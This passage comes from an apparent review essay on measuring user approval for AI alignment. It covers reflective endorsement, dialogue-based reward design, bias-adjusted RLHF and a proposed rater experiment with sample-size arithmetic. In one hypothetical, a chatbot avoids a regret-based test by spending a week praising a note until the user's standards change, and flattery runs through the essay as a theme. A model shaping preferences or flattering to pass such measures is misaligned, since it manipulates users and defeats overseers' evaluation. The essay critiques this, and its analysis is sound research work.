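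Agency in this sense is easier to separate from approval. A chatbot could support the brother's agency by telling him that there may be another side to the story and leaving the decision to him, whether or not he is later pleased with it. Measuring agency would mean testing what he understood and what options he thought he had. But the two ideas conflict when someone knowingly chooses flattery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and a knowing choice of flattery may well be one of those difficult cases.

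### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn reflective endorsement into a formula. They argue that people's preferences are layered, running from passing wants to lasting values, and that they change as people deal with an AI. They therefore judge everything that happened over a period, τ, by the preferences the person has at the end of it, θ. The AI's behaviour is acceptable only if

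D(τ; θ) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction on looking back and ε is the most that the designer will tolerate. D is high if she would now prefer some alternative that was readily available.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D, the user's dissatisfaction. One simple way is to subtract her rating of what she did from her rating of the best alternative. In the earlier condolence example, the user sent the fuller note, and a week later she rated it 5.9 and the plain note 7.5, so her dissatisfaction is 1.6. If ε is 1, her dissatisfaction exceeds it and the chatbot has failed.

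Now suppose the chatbot spent the week praising the fuller note's detail, so she never went back to caring mostly about tone. She still rates the fuller note 7.1 and the plain one 5.5, so she has nothing to regret. The chatbot passes, but only because it changed the standards she judges it by.

Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with further conditions. One limits how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. If her weight on tone would have returned to 0.7 without the chatbot but stayed at 0.3 with it, the shift is 0.4, and a limit of 0.2 would rule it out. Under another condition, the AI must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. Both help, but someone has to choose the limit and the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran say these choices involve value judgments. They also say that when the AI is teaching, a human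 tutor might be a better baseline than no intervention.

They also say that asking people about their preferences is itself an intervention, because in their model the way an AI asks for input can change those preferences. A request to list reasons could therefore change θ just before a researcher uses θ to judge everything else.

### Learning values through dialogue

This problem affects the method for learning what each person values in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). In the paper's first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled farmer in a simple grid world behaved respectfully towards three others. After participants commented on some examples, a language model listed the features they seemed to be using and suggested others to consider. Participants responded to these suggestions and were then asked about an example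 for which the system's prediction was uncertain. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

Participants then labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not. A language model given the conversation predicted their labels with 68% accuracy, adjusted for the uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes. A version given participants' comments on examples but no reflective dialogue was 59% accurate. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. None of the participants rated chatbot answers.

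Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue, and the researchers report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. A participant who had cared only about whether the farmer stayed on its own land might start to care about whether it cleared up rubbish because the system suggested it. The system would then predict her labels better partly because it had influenced them.

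This may not be a bad thing. Blair and colleagues think that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations and that reflection helps them do it well. A participant who had never thought about rubbish may be glad of the suggestion. But their results show only that the dialogue helps predict what people say a few minutes later. To learn more, they would have needed labels from people who had not had the dialogue, and new labels from everyone some weeks later.

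The advantage also depended on the task. In the driving study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels reached 79%, compared with 65% for the dialogue method. In the farming study, a network trained the same way reached only 59%. A developer with plenty of ratings from each person may have less need for a reflective conversation.

### Correcting the ratings instead

Developers could also leave raters alone and adjust their ratings afterwards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number, β, to the usual reward-model formula:

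P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

When β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When β is close to 0, the model expects the rater to choose almost at random, so her choice has little effect on the scores. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then set

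β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(c − D))

where c is a cut-off and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If k is 10 and c is 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, while one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the model expects a rater to prefer A 87% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

The test used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. In the training data, the biased answer was preferred to the correct one three times out of four. A model trained with the adjustment answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 2% when trained on the same data with a fixed β.

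That is a large improvement, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices instead of using raters, and every question had a known best answer. The results also depended on how well the judge could spot each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β when the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed when the judge did little better than guess.

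In the loan example, the judge would have to decide whether liking the flattering answer is a bias. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose that answer and 40 choose the candid one. The ordinary formula fits these choices best if the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher than the candid one. If the judge sets β to 0.5 for the 60 and leaves it at 1 for the others, the best fit has the flattering answer scoring about 0.4 lower. The developer would then train a chatbot to give the answer that most raters rejected, based on an AI's opinion of their motives.

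Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for a probability puzzle or the warfarin answers, but much less so for condolence notes. In effect, the judge estimates a person's idealised approval without consulting them.

The method has one clear advantage over prompting in that it leaves the original choices intact, so a developer who later doubts the judge can retrain the reward model without it. Once a rater has been prompted to list her reasons, nobody can recover the rating she would have given otherwise.

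### A test for approval that the survey created

Suppose a company asks users to list reasons before they choose between the two answers about the loan, and most then choose the candid one. Listing reasons may have revealed a preference for candour that users already had, or it may have created one that soon fades. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in the poster study, women who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their choice weeks later.

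An experiment could distinguish these possibilities fairly well. Researchers would show raters a user's request with a flattering answer and a candid one, and randomly assign each rater to one of five groups.

| Group | What raters do before choosing | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Nothing | The starting point for the others |
| Unrelated writing | Write for five minutes about their journey to work | With immediate rating, to show the effect of time and effort |
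| Listing reasons | Write for five minutes about what they like and dislike in each answer | With unrelated writing, to show the effect of giving reasons |
| Checking evidence | Spend five minutes reading the messages between the brother and sister | With unrelated writing, to show the effect of relevant facts |
| Delay | Wait a day, then see both answers again | With immediate rating, to show the effect of waiting |

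Two weeks after their first choice, all raters would choose again without any prompt. The researchers would mix the pair with others, change the order of the answers and not remind raters of their first choice. After raters had chosen again, the researchers would show them their first choice and ask whether they stand by it. The new choice has to come first because people often defend a choice they believe they made. Choice-blindness studies found that people did this even when they had not made that choice.

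The immediate group also has to choose twice. Many raters change their minds between sessions anyway, and without this group's second choices, the researchers could mistake those changes for a prompt's effect fading.

### Reading the results

Suppose 60% of the immediate group prefer the flattering answer, but only 45% of the group that lists reasons do. In the unrelated-writing group, 60% also prefer it, so listing reasons made the difference, not writing in general. Two weeks later, the immediate group is still at 60%.

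If the group that listed reasons is now at 58%, the prompt's effect has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 2:

(60 − 58) / (60 − 45) = 2/15, or about 13% of the original effect

These raters have mostly gone back to the opinion they would have had without the prompt, as Wilson and colleagues' theory of reversion predicts. A company that had surveyed them only once, after the prompt, could have said that 55% endorsed the candid answer on reflection. That figure would have been accurate for their approval at the time, but it would have been a mistake to present it as lasting approval.

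The fading would not prove that the reasons were bad, because raters can forget true things. If a rater looks up warfarin today and only vaguely remembers it in two weeks, a developer should prefer her earlier choice.

If 45% of the group still prefer the flattering answer, the company has a better case for calling that preference the raters' own opinion. The raters may have come to understand the situation better, but they may also have remembered their first choice and repeated it, or the prompt may have given them a new preference that lasted. To test whether they were only repeating themselves, the researchers could have some people list reasons without choosing, then ask for their first choice two weeks later. If 45% of these people also prefer the flattering answer, repeating an earlier choice can't explain the result.

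A lasting change of mind may still be for the worse, because a rater can talk herself into a mistake and never correct it. To show that a new preference is better, researchers need a standard other than whether it lasts.

In the loan example, the evidence group's ratings help show whether listing reasons improved people's judgments. If only 35% of raters prefer the flattering answer after reading the messages, listing reasons has moved people in the same direction as the evidence did. If 60% of the evidence group still prefer it, perhaps because the messages show that the sister had promised to repay the money by March, listing reasons has moved people away from what better-informed raters think. That would be a bad sign even if the 45% figure never changed.

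The condolence notes have no such group because there is nothing to look up. Researchers would have to rely on evidence of raters' existing taste or on whether people who sent a note were glad they did. For real disputes between siblings, they could follow users for a few months and ask both siblings how things went.

The interpretation could also change if the immediate group's figure fell from 60% to 45% at its second choice without listing reasons, while the group that listed reasons stayed at 45% throughout. The company could then use five minutes of listing reasons to forecast lasting approval, because the result would match what raters thought two weeks later. It would also have little reason to fear that the form had created the lower figure.

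### How many raters it would take

The number of raters depends mostly on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two percentages is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of raters in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 60% against 50%,

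n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researchers would need about 390 raters per group, or 1,950 in all, with each rater making one comparison. If 20% did not return after two weeks, the researchers would need to start with about 490 per group to have enough second choices.

Detecting the hypothetical drop from 60% to 45% would take only about 175 raters per group, while detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would take more than 1,500. These figures are for a single test. If the researchers compared each of the other four groups with the immediate group and wanted to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, they would need about 550 raters per group to detect the ten-point difference.

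Showing that an effect has disappeared is harder than showing that it has shrunk. With 390 raters per group, the study could easily detect that the share choosing the flattering answer, among people who listed reasons, had risen back from 45% to 58%. But the remaining gap between 58% and 60% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so up to nine of the original 15 points might remain. Reliably detecting a two-point gap would take about 9,500 raters per group.
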